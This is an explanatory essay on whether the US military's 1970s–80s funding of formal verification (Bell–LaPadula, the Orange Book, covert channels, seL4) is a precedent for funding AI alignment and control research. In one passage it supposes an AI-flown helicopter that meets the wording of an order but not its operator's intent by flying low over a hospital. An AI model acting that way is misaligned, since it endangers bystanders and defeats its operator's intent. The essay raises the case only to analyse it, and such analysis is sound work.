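# Security-agency funding of formal methods as a precedent for alignment funding

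## Formal methods, mission assurance and the argument from precedent

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, designing and checking computer systems. From the 1970s the US military and intelligence agencies paid for research into them, because missions had come to depend on computers that nobody could show to be trustworthy. In 1972 a panel reporting to the Air Force complained that no existing computer could safely hold secrets of different classification levels while people with different clearances shared it. The panel put the cost of the resulting inefficiency at $100 million a year, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger's history, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997).

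The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* makes a similar complaint about AI. It says engineers often cannot explain why a large language model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or wherever else lives are at stake. The plan recommends research into interpretability (how a model produces its behaviour), control (keeping an AI system within bounds) and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs that an attacker has crafted). Much of this overlaps with research on alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour what they ought to be. If defence money advanced the science of trustworthy software, will it do the same for alignment?

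Five public bodies matter most to the comparison. The US Air Force commissioned the 1972 study and then funded the most influential mathematical model of computer security. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's classified communications, housed the centre that rated computer systems against the Orange Book, the Defense Department's security criteria of 1983 and 1985. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran HACMS, a programme that put verified software into a quadcopter and a helicopter between 2012 and 2017. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds university research, is DARPA's partner in AI Forge, a 2026 programme on the three topics in the Action Plan. The AI testing centre at NIST, the US standards agency, evaluates commercial AI systems for risks to national security under voluntary agreements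 with their developers. It succeeded the US AI Safety Institute and appears in the Action Plan as CAISI, but was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

### What a proof adds to testing

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must and must not do. Take a tiny program whose job is to strip the minus sign from a whole number:

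```
size(x):
    if x >= 0 then return x
    else return -x
```

A reasonable specification would be: for every whole number x, the result is at least 0, and it equals either x or −x.

A tester runs the program on a few numbers, such as 7, 0 and −12, and compares the results with the specification. Each success is evidence that the program works for that number and weaker evidence that it works for others. A proof covers every whole number, each of which is either at least 0 or below 0. If x is at least 0, the program returns x, which satisfies both halves of the specification. If x is below 0, the program returns −x, which is above 0 and also satisfies both halves. The program therefore meets its specification for every whole number. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a written specification, usually with a machine-checked proof, in which a separate program confirms each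 step.

The same program can fail on a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits. These numbers range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest has no positive counterpart. On most machines, negating it gives −2,147,483,648 again, and the program returns a negative number, which it should never do. A million random tests have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting that input. Anyone who attempts the proof using the machine's own arithmetic will find the problem, because "−x is above 0" no longer follows from "x is below 0" and the checker rejects that step.

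(For a program this small, a tester could just try all 4.3 billion inputs. With two such inputs instead of one, at a billion tests a second, the job would take more than 580 years.)

The example also shows how a proof can mislead. The original argument was valid, but only for numbers of unlimited size, which the machine does not have. If the specification had required only a result of at least 0, a useless program that always returns 0 would have passed. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, warn that a proof applies only where its assumptions hold, and that what it guarantees may be weaker than what the user needs.

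Full-sized software shows the same pattern. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, tested compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions) by feeding them randomly generated code, and in 2011 he reported 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, but these were in a front end that the proof did not then cover and in the hardware model on which the proof relied. Regehr's tool found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested, but found none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. Verification seems to have removed a whole class of error from the code the proof covered, leaving errors in the assumptions behind it.

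Security people had a particular reason to want this, because attackers search for the odd cases that ordinary users run into only by accident. Even a failure rate of one in four billion is therefore not reassuring. Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who commissioned the 1972 study, argued that a system might survive a team of hired attackers only because the team lacked skill or imagination. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that serious teams seemed always to get in, even after expensive repairs. Scale can create the same need without any attacker. Engineers at Amazon Web Services turned to formal methods because events that occur once in a million operations happen there every second.

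Formal methods differ greatly in what they prove and the work they require, so the word "verified" means little unless the verified property is specified. Infer, a tool that Facebook built, checks a change to the company's code in under ten minutes, but it establishes only that certain common errors are absent. seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) of about 10,000 lines of code, is at the other extreme. Fisher and colleagues put its correctness proof at about 480,000 lines and 11 person-years of work, compared with two person-years to design and write the code.

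### Mission assurance and its neighbours

The US Department of Defense's definition of mission assurance covers more than software. *DoD Directive 3020.40 Mission Assurance (MA)* (2016) describes a process to "protect or ensure the continued function and resilience of capabilities and assets" that are critical to the department's essential functions, in any operating environment or condition. The assets include people, buildings and supply chains as well as networks and information systems. The directive also covers many causes of loss, and includes fire prevention and energy supply along with cybersecurity and counterterrorism.

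Under the directive, the acquisition and reliability of weapon systems may fall outside the scope of mission assurance, so verified flight software for a military helicopter might not officially count. People who use this work as a precedent for AI therefore need the looser idea that systems a mission depends on should keep working, including under attack. The term is also newer than the work. The 1972 Air Force panel wrote about "secure computing", and it is fair to describe its concern as mission assurance in retrospect, given that $100 million.

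How does this differ from safety, security and alignment? Consider an unmanned helicopter with orders to photograph a bridge.

Mission assurance concerns whether a helicopter's photographs arrive despite bad weather or enemy action. Safety concerns accidents, and NIST defines it as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Security concerns successful attacks. A helicopter that never leaves its hangar is safe and probably secure, but it fails its mission. One that sends back its photographs and then crashes into a house has completed its mission but failed at safety. If an enemy secretly copies the photographs in transit, security has failed even if the flight went to plan.

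Alignment becomes a separate question once an AI model flies the aircraft and has to decide how to carry out the order. If it gets the photographs by flying just above a hospital roof, which its operator (the person or organisation running the system) never thought to forbid, it has followed the wording of the order but not the operator's intent. A defence sponsor and an alignment researcher would both want that fixed. If the operator instead wants something wrong and the model does it flawlessly, the mission succeeds, but whether the model is aligned depends on whose intentions or values should govern it. That is disputed, and no definition of mission assurance settles it.

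These aims overlap in practice. In some versions of the Boeing 777, the seat entertainment units are physically connected to flight-critical computers, so the aircraft's developers had to make sure that passengers could not interfere with the flight controls. They tested this safety property by hiring people to attempt break-ins, a technique borrowed from security.

### The argument in four premises

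Put as plainly as possible, the argument from precedent runs like this:

1. Security agencies funded verification heavily.
2. Their money produced foundational work that others would not have paid for.
3. What the mission needed was close to what safety needs.
4. Alignment research funded on the same grounds shares the features that mattered.

Therefore defence funding should advance alignment research too.

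The stated grounds look alike. The National Security Commission on AI warned in 2021 that AI systems that seem unreliable or unpredictable will "stall out", because leaders will not adopt them and operators will not trust them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* repeats the warning as a reason to fund interpretability. DARPA justifies AI Forge similarly, on the hypothesis that early-stage research of this kind can speed AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. But the same justification could lead to quite different research, so the similarity does not establish premise 4 by itself.

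Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would be only probable, because it rests on a single historical case. It is also unclear what "advance" means. A field can gain theorems, tools and trained people while the systems in daily use stay the same, and a funder of alignment research presumably cares about both kinds of progress.

The best way to test the claim of heavy funding is to look at budgets. The claim would be doubtful if the agencies spent little compared with universities, companies and foreign governments, or if their funding came in bursts too short to build up a body of skilled people. The second could have happened, since the Air Force programme abruptly lost its funding in 1976. Nobody will get an exact total, because computer security researchers with NSA grants could not openly name the agency as their source of funds, and much of the detail was still classified when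 MacKenzie and Pottinger wrote. The NSA's visible share is therefore best treated as a minimum.

Even generous funding would prove little if someone else would have paid for the same work. Similar results produced elsewhere with other funding would count against premise 2, as would a sponsor that arrived after the hardest part was done. Fisher and colleagues, two of them at DARPA, say that the existence of seL4 and CompCert, which came from research institutes in Australia and France, was crucial to the agency's decision to fund HACMS. A sponsor can also hinder the work it funds. Because of the connection with computer security, some automated theorem provers (programs that search for proofs) were classed as auxiliary military equipment for export control. If restrictions like that kept tools from people who would have improved them, that harm should be weighed against the benefits of the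 grants.

The third premise, that mission needs were close to safety needs, can mean two things. It may mean that the agencies wanted the same properties that safety requires. Any system that met the sponsor's definition of success but could still hurt people or give wrong answers would be evidence against this. Secrecy is the obvious concern, since a computer that refuses every request leaks nothing but may still be unsafe. Or the premise may mean only that the same methods serve both purposes, which is easier to believe, because a proof checker works the same way whether the theorem concerns leaked files or aircraft brakes. MacKenzie and Pottinger ended their history with a similar hope, that skills painstakingly developed for security would go on to serve safety. The evidence against this second reading would be skills and tools that were never applied to safety, or that needed so much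 rebuilding first that the security money saved little.

Premise 4 is the most open to objection, because it applies a result about one technology to another. Our little program had a one-sentence specification and two cases to check. The two funding programmes are only superficially alike if verification succeeded mainly because its targets were small and had rules that people could write down, and if nobody can write a comparable specification for an AI model's behaviour. The premise would also be weaker if AI companies would fund the same research anyway for commercial reasons, since public money would then add less than it did in the 1970s.

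A further objection comes from *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which argues that national-security reasoning is speeding the adoption of AI while lowering safety and security thresholds, and that this may end up weakening the United States against China. On this view, the agency that pays for assurance also wants to deploy quickly. The objection would be strong if agencies deployed models before the research could show whether they were fit for use, or accepted weaker evidence so as to deploy sooner. It would be much weaker if they held back systems that failed, since refusing to buy an unproven model gives its developer a reason to show that it is fit for use.

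## The definition of security the US military paid for

Until the 1960s a computer usually ran one person's program at a time, and the military could protect its secrets by locking the room. Time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals, which put their programs and data in the same memory. Universities worried mainly about one program overwriting another. But in a 1967 talk at a computer conference, which MacKenzie and Pottinger quote at length, Bernard Peters of the NSA said the armed services had to treat users' programs as hostile and protect against illegal reading as much as illegal writing. He said the products then on sale prevented only illegal writing. He also wanted designers to keep the critical code small so that some authority could certify it. He estimated that all this would add perhaps 10 percent to the cost of an operating system, which was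 optimistic.

Around the same time, a defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on a mainframe it was using for a classified aircraft project, and the Defense Department realised it had no policy on such sharing. A task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military, spent more than two years on the problem. Its findings, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), became known as the Ware report. The task force concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal, but not an open one, with uncleared users on unprotected lines.

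The Air Force wanted open systems. Its Military Airlift Command mostly flew unclassified cargo and passengers, but occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. It wanted uncleared staff to keep using the computers that held the details of those missions. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with secret clearances to build models that analysts would run on top-secret data. Neither organisation gave up after the Ware report, Lipner writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. He served on the panel that Roger Schell set up in 1972 to find a solution.

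James Anderson, a computer consultant, wrote up that panel's work in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The panel's claim that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year comes from a footnote in that report. The panel took the Air Force's yearly spending on data processing, $342 million, and added $5 million for physical security. It then estimated that workarounds, such as buying separate computers for separate secrets, raised the cost of a system by about 40%. If $347 million includes a 40% markup, the markup is $99 million. (The footnote describes the 40% as a share of the total, which would make $139 million, so the panel presumably meant a markup.) The panel's range for individual systems ran from 10% to over 100%, so the $100 million is a rough figure, and it came from people who were asking for a research budget.

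The budget was $8 million over six years for a secure prototype. Another $21.6 million was for related work, including encrypted terminals, interim fixes and longer-term studies. Only $300,000 of the $8 million was for a mathematical model of security, but UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) still takes students step by step through the model that came out of the Air Force's effort.

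### A small program that checks everything

One attempt described by the panel suggests that repairing the Air Force's existing computers would not have made them secure. After a successful break-in exercise, the user and the manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to it, which took 10 to 15 person-years. A second break-in exercise then succeeded with less than one person-week of effort.

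Schell proposed instead to put all the checking in one place, called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a file or a device, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program and its user may do. The panel required the mechanism that does this to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely. The software part of the mechanism is the security kernel.

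GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe, met none of the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when working for a user on tasks such as input or output. Several teams had already broken into the system. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, whereas a demonstration kernel that the Air Force commissioned from MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, had about 1,000.

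One could plausibly prove a theorem about a thousand instructions, but would first have to decide which theorem to prove. The panel complained that the Ware report's criteria were necessary for security but not sufficient. It wanted a model of a secure system, a proof that the model was secure, and a demonstration that the working system matched the model.

### No read up, no write down

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, two researchers at MITRE, developed the model with Air Force funding. Their *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) gave the first results, and by 1976 they had reached the version below. Three Air Force officers, Schell, Downey and Popek, had written internal working notes in the second half of 1972 that, by the officers' own account, influenced both the Anderson report and Bell and LaPadula's work.

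In the model, a subject is anything that acts, such as a user or a program running for a user. An object is anything that holds information, such as a file. Every subject and object has a security level, made up of a rank (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret) and a set of compartments, such as nuclear weapons data. One level dominates another, written ≥ here, if its rank is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. Two levels are not comparable if neither dominates the other, as with top secret without the nuclear compartment and secret with it.

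The state of the system at any moment includes the accesses in progress, each of which is a triple (s, o, x), meaning that subject s has access of type x to object o. It also includes a table M of permissions and three functions. These are clear(s), the subject's clearance; cur(s), the level at which the subject is currently working, which its clearance must dominate; and class(o), the object's classification. A state is secure if every access in progress meets these conditions:

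```
Simple security:   if x is read or write,   clear(s) ≥ class(o)

Star property:     if x is read,            cur(s) ≥ class(o)
                   if x is append,          class(o) ≥ cur(s)
                   if x is write,           class(o) = cur(s)

Discretionary:     x is in the table entry M(s, o)
```

"Write" here means both reading and altering an object, while "append" means adding to it without reading it. Simple security amounts to "no read up", and the star property, which Bell and LaPadula wrote with an asterisk, amounts to "no write down". The discretionary condition is ordinary file permission, which users can grant to one another as long as the other conditions still hold.

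The military had never needed a star property for paper documents, because it trusted people with clearances not to copy secrets into unclassified folders. It could not safely extend that trust to programs, because the person who runs a program rarely knows everything it does.

Suppose an analyst with a secret clearance runs a text formatter on a secret file called "plan". Somebody has hidden a Trojan horse in the formatter. Daniel Edwards of the NSA introduced this term for code that does something illicit while the program does its advertised job. The hidden code tries to copy "plan" into "notes", an unclassified file that the attacker can read. The analyst has permission to use both files.

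1. The formatter, working at the secret level, asks to read "plan". Its clearance and its current level both equal the file's classification, and the permission is in the table, so the system grants the request.
2. The formatter asks to append to "notes". The star property requires class(notes) ≥ cur(formatter), which here means unclassified ≥ secret. That is false, so the system refuses, and the state stays as it was.

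Without the star property the copy would have succeeded, because simple security doesn't restrict appending and the analyst's own permissions cover the file. Starting the formatter at the unclassified level wouldn't help the attacker either, because the formatter could then write to "notes" but not read "plan". The best thing about the model is that nobody has to search the formatter, or any other ordinary program, for hidden code.

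A computer passes through far too many states for anyone to check them all. Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem reduces the work. A system is secure in every state it reaches if and only if it starts in a secure state and each step follows two rules:

- any access that the step adds meets the conditions under the new levels and permissions;
- the step removes any existing access that would no longer meet them.

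The proof is by induction. The starting state is secure by assumption. If state n is secure, every access in state n + 1 is either new, and meets the conditions because of the rule on additions, or left over from state n, and meets them because of the rule on removals. State n + 1 is therefore secure, and so is every later state. Conversely, if a step broke either rule, the next state would contain a forbidden access and would not be secure.

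In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel design that precisely followed such a model was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never contemplated, a property that would appeal to a sponsor.

### Printers and file locks

The star property proved too simple as soon as MITRE applied it to a real kernel. A print spooler, for example, collects everybody's files and queues them for the printers. It has to work at the top-secret level to read top-secret files, but the star property then stops it from adding a secret file to the queue for secret documents. The spooler has to break the rule unless the owner buys a separate printing system for each level. Bell and LaPadula therefore allowed designers to name certain subjects as trusted, and applied the star property only to the rest.

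The theorem remains true after this change, but it no longer guarantees that the spooler keeps top-secret text out of an unclassified printout. Somebody has to prove that separately. Real systems also needed trusted programs for backups and network connections, and every exemption added to the code that needed a proof, which the kernel was meant to keep small.

Covert channels, which pass information through some part of the computer that the model does not treat as an object, are a harder problem. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of a file lock, which stops anyone from writing to a file while someone else is reading it. Suppose a Trojan horse is running at the top-secret level, an accomplice's program is running with no clearance, and both can open the same unclassified file. The Trojan horse opens the file for reading to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0. The accomplice's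 program then tries to write to the file, and treats a refusal as a 1 and a success as a 0. Both programs obey the rules, since a top-secret subject may read an unclassified file and an uncleared subject may write to one.

At an illustrative rate of one attempt every hundredth of a second, the programs could leak 100 bits a second. A ten-page document with 3,000 characters a page, at 8 bits a character, contains 240,000 bits and would take 40 minutes to leak. Other people's use of the file would cause errors. If one bit in ten arrives wrong at random, each attempt carries 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits of information, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and the document takes 75 minutes.

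The developers of a security kernel for IBM's System/370 computers concluded that the best they could do was reduce covert channels to "acceptable bandwidths". The acceptable bandwidth depends on the secret. At one bit a second, the ten-page document would take nearly three days to leak, but a 56-bit key (the length in the US encryption standard of 1977) would take under a minute. Slowing a channel also tends to slow the computer for other users.

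### System Z

In 1985, John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory challenged Bell and LaPadula's definition of security in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*. He reversed the star property, so that a program could copy secrets into unclassified files (his example was the *Washington Post*), and proved a Basic Security Theorem for the altered definition. His proof used the same induction as theirs, which works whatever the conditions are. McLean concluded that the original theorem was no reason to believe that Bell and LaPadula had defined security correctly. He also noticed that the theorem was false as printed, because their definition of a secure system didn't restrict the starting state, but this was easy to fix.

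*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean 1987) then gave an example that uses Bell and LaPadula's own conditions unchanged. Its System Z starts in a secure state and can take only one kind of step. When a subject requests any type of access to an object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest security level, enters the permission in the table, and grants the access. The equal levels satisfy simple security and the star property, and the table entry satisfies the discretionary condition. System Z is therefore secure under Bell and LaPadula's definition, even though any subject can read any object by requesting access.

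A less absurd system can have the same fault. A program could read a secret file, close it, lower its own current level to unclassified, and then write what it still holds in memory into an unclassified file. Every state passes the test because the definition applies to one state at a time, while the leak happens across several. McLean also mentioned this danger, and credited a colleague, Debbie Cooper, with the underlying point about what programs can retain in memory.

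Bell was unimpressed, and in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* (1988) he distinguished "defined-security", the conditions the model was built to analyse, from "intuitive-security", everything people mean by the word. He and LaPadula had offered the model only as a treatment of defined-security. He argued that nobody blames Newton for leaving nuclear forces out of his account of the solar system. Bell thought that a step like System Z's was not necessarily insecure even in the intuitive sense, and designers who did not want it could exclude it by adding the principle of tranquility, which prohibits changing the level of an object in use. An early volume of the model had included that principle.

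McLean had already heard the tranquility defence in a 1986 online discussion. He answered that the 1976 statement of the model left out the tranquility principle and that one of the model's own sample rules violated it, with good reason, because a system whose security levels could never change would be too rigid to use.

Bell is right that adding one condition rules out System Z. McLean's argument still seems stronger, because somebody has to notice that the condition is missing, and the theorem, which holds either way, doesn't help with that. Donald Good, who had developed one of the period's main program-verification systems, pointed out in *The Foundations of Computer Security* that the Orange Book also treated a system as secure if it passed only through secure states.

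### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, two computer scientists at SRI International in California, published a definition with no mention of reading or writing. Divide the users into High, who handle secrets, and Low, who must not learn them. High does not interfere with Low if nothing that High does makes any difference to what Low sees. To put it formally, let α be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let purge(α) be the same sequence with High's commands deleted. The system is secure if, for every α,

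```
what Low sees after α  =  what Low sees after purge(α)
```

The system with the file lock fails the test because Low sees different things in α and purge(α). In α, High opens the file and Low then tries to write to it, so Low sees a refusal. In purge(α), Low's write succeeds. System Z also fails. If High types a word into a secret file and Low then asks to read the file, Low sees the word, but with High's command deleted, Low does not. The definition also rules out timing leaks, provided that the model of the system includes what Low can learn from a clock.

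One drawback of this definition is that it makes proofs harder, because it compares whole histories of the machine, and there are infinitely many. In 1984, Goguen and Meseguer dealt with much of this difficulty through a method called unwinding, which needs only facts about single steps. The prover sorts the system's states into groups whose states Low cannot tell apart. The prover then only has to show that High's commands never move the system out of its current group, and that each of Low's commands takes all the states in a group to states that also share a group.

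The effect on the system's users is probably worse. Low must never have to wait, get an error message or find the disk full because of something High did. The straightforward way to ensure this is to give each side a fixed share of the memory, disk and processor time, but a share sits idle whenever its owner has nothing to do. The military had adopted time-sharing to stop wasting expensive machines.

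Some useful systems violate the definition no matter how their designers divide up the hardware. An encryption device turns High's message into scrambled text and sends it over a public line. Low can see that text, and would not have seen it if High had sent nothing, so the device interferes even if nobody can unscramble the message. Designers have to make an exception for it, much as they did for the print spooler. The definition is still usable on a small enough system. The developers of the seL4 microkernel later proved that the microkernel satisfies a version of noninterference, though that version does not cover timing.

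### What the definition left out

Despite these faults, the Bell–LaPadula model gave verification research an exact statement to prove, which it badly needed. Academics were already working on program proof by 1972, but most buyers of software could not have written such a statement. The military could, because its long-standing written rules about who may see which documents already had an ordering that a mathematician could use. The sponsor therefore supplied an exact problem as well as money, which counts in favour of the precedent. The research groups at SRI that tried to prove an operating system secure in the 1970s took the model as their target.

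The choice of target also determined which kind of security was formalized mathematically. The Ware task force had considered outside attack, accidental disclosure, internal subversion and denial of use to legitimate users. Bell and LaPadula's conditions are about disclosure and omit denial of use entirely.

The definition also did little to protect integrity, meaning the protection of data from improper changes. Under the star property, a subject may append to an object if class(o) ≥ cur(s). An unclassified program with an entry in the permission table may therefore add any data to a top-secret file. This doesn't threaten secrecy, because the information only flows upwards. But it could be ruinous for a bank, where the file might be a ledger, because a clerk who can add payments can empty the accounts, which is a greater danger than being able to read them.

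In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that businesses cared most about preventing fraud and error, and that the rules they used to prevent them had no counterpart in a scheme of classification levels. Staff may change the accounts only through approved procedures that keep the books in balance. No one person may carry out every part of a transaction, so the employee who orders goods does not also approve the payment. Whether someone may alter a record therefore depends on the procedure they are using and on who did the previous step, neither of which is part of a clearance.

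The sponsors also funded work on integrity. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE and working for the Air Force, reversed the Bell–LaPadula rules in 1977, so that a program could not read less trustworthy data or write to more trustworthy data. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that SRI's operating system design had integrity conditions as well as secrecy ones. Landwehr (1981) told designers to decide first what "secure" meant for their particular needs, and gave an example for a private company that also concerned secrecy, the nondisclosure of confidential accounting data. McLean went further and suggested that there might be several concepts of security with only a family resemblance, each needing its own definition. Even so, the Defense Department based its criteria on the secrecy rules.

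This counts against the strict reading of premise 3, that the agencies wanted the same properties that safety requires. A flight computer could meet every Bell–LaPadula condition while an unclassified program added false waypoints to its secret route file. The looser reading, that the same methods serve both purposes, is fairly well supported, and the best evidence for it is McLean's criticism of the theorem. If the induction works even for a rule that discloses secrets, it will also work for a rule about waypoints once someone has written that rule down.

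## What counted as proof under the Orange Book

The Bell–LaPadula model gave the military something exact to prove, but it did not specify how much of a computer the proof had to cover or who would check it. Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official who had run computer security research at DARPA, wanted manufacturers to build secure systems as ordinary products and a government centre to rate them. In 1978 he launched a programme to bring this about, and MITRE drew up its rating scale.

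Nibaldi (1979), in *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems*, set out seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. A level 0 system offered no evidence that it protected information. Level 1 systems had passwords and some control over who could use which files, and level 2 systems also enforced the military's classification rules. At level 3, developers had to gather the code that did the protecting into one isolated part of the system. Up to that point, confidence came mainly from testing. The top three levels required formal verification, and they differed in how far down into the machine it went:

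```
security model  <--  design specification  <--  source code  <--  machine code
               level 4                    level 5           level 6
```

A level 4 developer had to prove that the design specification obeyed the security model. Level 5 added a proof that the source code matched the design. Level 6 extended verification to the compiled machine code and the hardware, though Nibaldi would have accepted a check of the machine code against verified source code instead of a full proof. She considered level 5 somewhat beyond the state of the art and did not expect verification to reach level 6 in the 1980s.

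A small example shows what separates level 4 from level 5. Suppose a design specification has this rule for opening a file to read it:

```
open(s, o):
    if clear(s) ≥ class(o) then grant s read access to o
    else refuse
```

The proof that this rule obeys simple security is short. The rule grants access only when clear(s) ≥ class(o), which is exactly the condition that simple security sets. Now suppose the programmer writes this:

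```
if rank(s) >= rank(o) then grant(s, o)
```

The program compares ranks but not compartments, so an officer with a top-secret clearance but without the nuclear compartment can open a secret file on nuclear weapons. The design proof is still valid, but the program enforces a different rule. A code proof would fail at the step from "rank(s) ≥ rank(o)" to "clear(s) ≥ class(o)", because the second does not follow from the first. Nibaldi warned that a correct design does not imply a correct implementation, and she kept functional testing at level 4.

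Level 4 could still catch mistakes that testers would probably miss. It called for an invariant proof, which shows that every operation in the design preserves a condition such as simple security. It also called for a flow analysis, which looks for forbidden flows of information, including covert channels. For example, one program can signal another by filling the disk, so that the second program gets a "disk full" message. Nibaldi expected design verification to find channels of that kind, but not those that depend on timing.

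### Four attempts at proof

When Nibaldi wrote, several teams had spent years trying to do what her upper levels described. SRI International began its Provably Secure Operating System, or PSOS, in 1973. Government agencies responsible for secure computing supported SRI's verification work. The team specified a whole operating system because it thought a kernel would tie the design to one security model. It split the design into a hierarchy of modules and wrote a 400-page formal specification.

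MacKenzie and Pottinger report that SRI did much work on proving that the specification obeyed the security model, and some on proving that the code matched the specification. In 1980, after seven years, the team's report suggested that PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system". Somebody might one day prove the design all the way down to the implementation.

A group at the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to run the Unix operating system securely on a PDP-11 minicomputer. It concentrated on verifying the kernel's lowest-level code and paid less attention to specifications. The group verified 35 to 40 per cent of the kernel but never finished. Its members said that verifying the whole kernel was feasible given enough resources. That may be true, but the verified share is a poor guide to the remaining work if the hardest parts came last.

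The Defense Department had a more basic problem with Autodin II, a planned network for messages at several classification levels. Its request for proposals had not adequately defined "kernel" or the requirements for formal specification. The 1976 contract went to a team that promised a security kernel and formal verification, and the parties ended up in court over what "formal specification" meant. The network got its security certification two and a half years late, and the department cancelled it in 1982.

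By contrast, the developers of the Encrypted Packet Interface, a communications security program of over 4,000 lines, completed it successfully and proved properties of the code itself. The verification researchers Young and McHugh later used it as a benchmark. They estimated that a highly trained specialist could produce perhaps two to six verified lines of code per working day, and that fewer than 200 such specialists existed.

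What would that rate mean for a kernel of 10,000 lines, at 250 working days a year?

```
10,000 lines ÷ 6 lines a day  ≈ 1,670 days  ≈  7 person-years
10,000 lines ÷ 2 lines a day  = 5,000 days  = 20 person-years
```

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor, SCOMP, had a kernel of about that size. It also had some 10,000 lines of trusted software outside the kernel, which would double the estimate to between 13 and 40 person-years. A kernel that the Digital Equipment Corporation was developing for its VAX computers had almost 50,000 statements. If each statement is counted as a line, the estimate for that kernel is 33 to 100 person-years.

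The estimate for 10,000 lines is within reason for a military project, since five specialists could have finished in between 16 months and four years. But it is probably too low, because it is based on effort growing in proportion to length. The parts of a kernel share data, so a change to one part can invalidate a proof about another. Nibaldi also noted that verification could not yet handle concurrency, meaning several activities going on at once, and a time-sharing kernel has to manage concurrency.

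The seL4 proof took 11 person-years, or roughly 3.6 lines of code per person-day, which is still well within Young and McHugh's range. This suggests that slowness alone did not defeat the kernel projects of the 1970s. It may have mattered more whether the tools and methods of the time could complete a proof at all.

Young and McHugh published their figures in 1987, too late to influence the Orange Book, but the problem was already clear when the book was written. Walker had written in 1980 that the spread of trusted systems depended more on progress in verification than on any other single activity. He had made verification his programme's main technical effort, but progress was still slow.

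### Seven classes, and one that vanished

The Defense Department set up its Computer Security Center at the NSA in 1981. The centre was chartered to write criteria, evaluate products against them, and conduct and sponsor research. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* gives an insider's account of what followed. Its author, Schaefer, became the centre's chief scientist in April 1982 and helped write the Orange Book.

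The authors disagreed at first over whether to have a scale at all. A MITRE report proposed that developers choose from a menu of requirements to suit each product's intended use. Roger Schell, by then the centre's deputy director, thought this would confuse the people who bought computers for the military. He argued that they knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare competing technical ideas, so they needed a short list in strict order. Schell won, and a colleague labelled the classes like bond ratings.

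The centre published the criteria in 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued them as an official standard. Each class in the table includes the requirements of the class in the row above and adds its own.

| Class | Protection | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| D | Too little for any other class | An evaluation that the product failed |
| C1 | Logins, and file permissions that users control | Tests for obvious ways round the controls |
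| C2 | Permissions for individual users, and a log that ties actions to people | Tests that also cover the log |
| B1 | Classification labels, with no read up and no write down | An informal or formal model of the rules, and a team's search for flaws in design and code |
| B2 | Labels on everything that users' programs can reach, and attention to covert channels | A formal model of the rules |
| B3 | A reference monitor simple enough to analyse, and high resistance to break-ins | A "convincing argument" that the described design fits the model |
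| A1 | The same as B3 | A formal specification of the design, verified against the model |

An A1 system therefore did nothing that a B3 system did not. Customers who chose A1 over B3 were paying for better evidence, along with stricter control over changes and delivery. The standard set five conditions for that evidence:

- a formal model of the security rules, with a proof that it was consistent with its axioms;
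- a formal specification of the top level of the design;
- a demonstration that the specification fitted the model, using formal techniques where tools existed and informal ones elsewhere;
- an informal demonstration that the hardware and software matched the specification;
- a formal analysis of covert channels, with a justification for any that remained.

In Nibaldi's chain, A1 required a proof for the link between model and design but relied on human judgement for the link between design and code. If a programmer forgot about compartments, the mistake would be caught only if a tester or careful reader noticed it. The testing rules reflected this difference by allowing testers to find "a few correctable implementation flaws" in an A1 system, but no design flaws.

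The Orange Book's first draft, of May 1982, included a class above A1 that the published version left out. This class, A2, was for systems with a machine-checkable demonstration that the implementation matched the verified specification. The draft described A1 as just at the state of the art and named SCOMP among the candidates, but it described A2 as well beyond the state of the art and named no candidate.

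A2 survived in the drafts until January 1983. Schaefer says the authors removed it because nobody could reach it and they would have to redefine it if proving code ever became practical. They replaced it with a page called "Beyond Class (A1)", where they wrote that verification would eventually extend to source code and admitted that this had "proven to be a difficult task" for operating systems. At least one customer later demanded an A2 product anyway, so that the product would not become obsolete.

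Proof also could not make up for a missing feature. KVM/370, a secure version of an IBM operating system, was another of the draft's candidates for A1. According to Schaefer, it satisfied all the requirements for architecture and formal verification. It gave users separate simulated computers, but when several people shared one, its kernel could not distinguish their individual actions. It therefore lacked the individual permissions and accountability that even the C classes required, and would have received a D.

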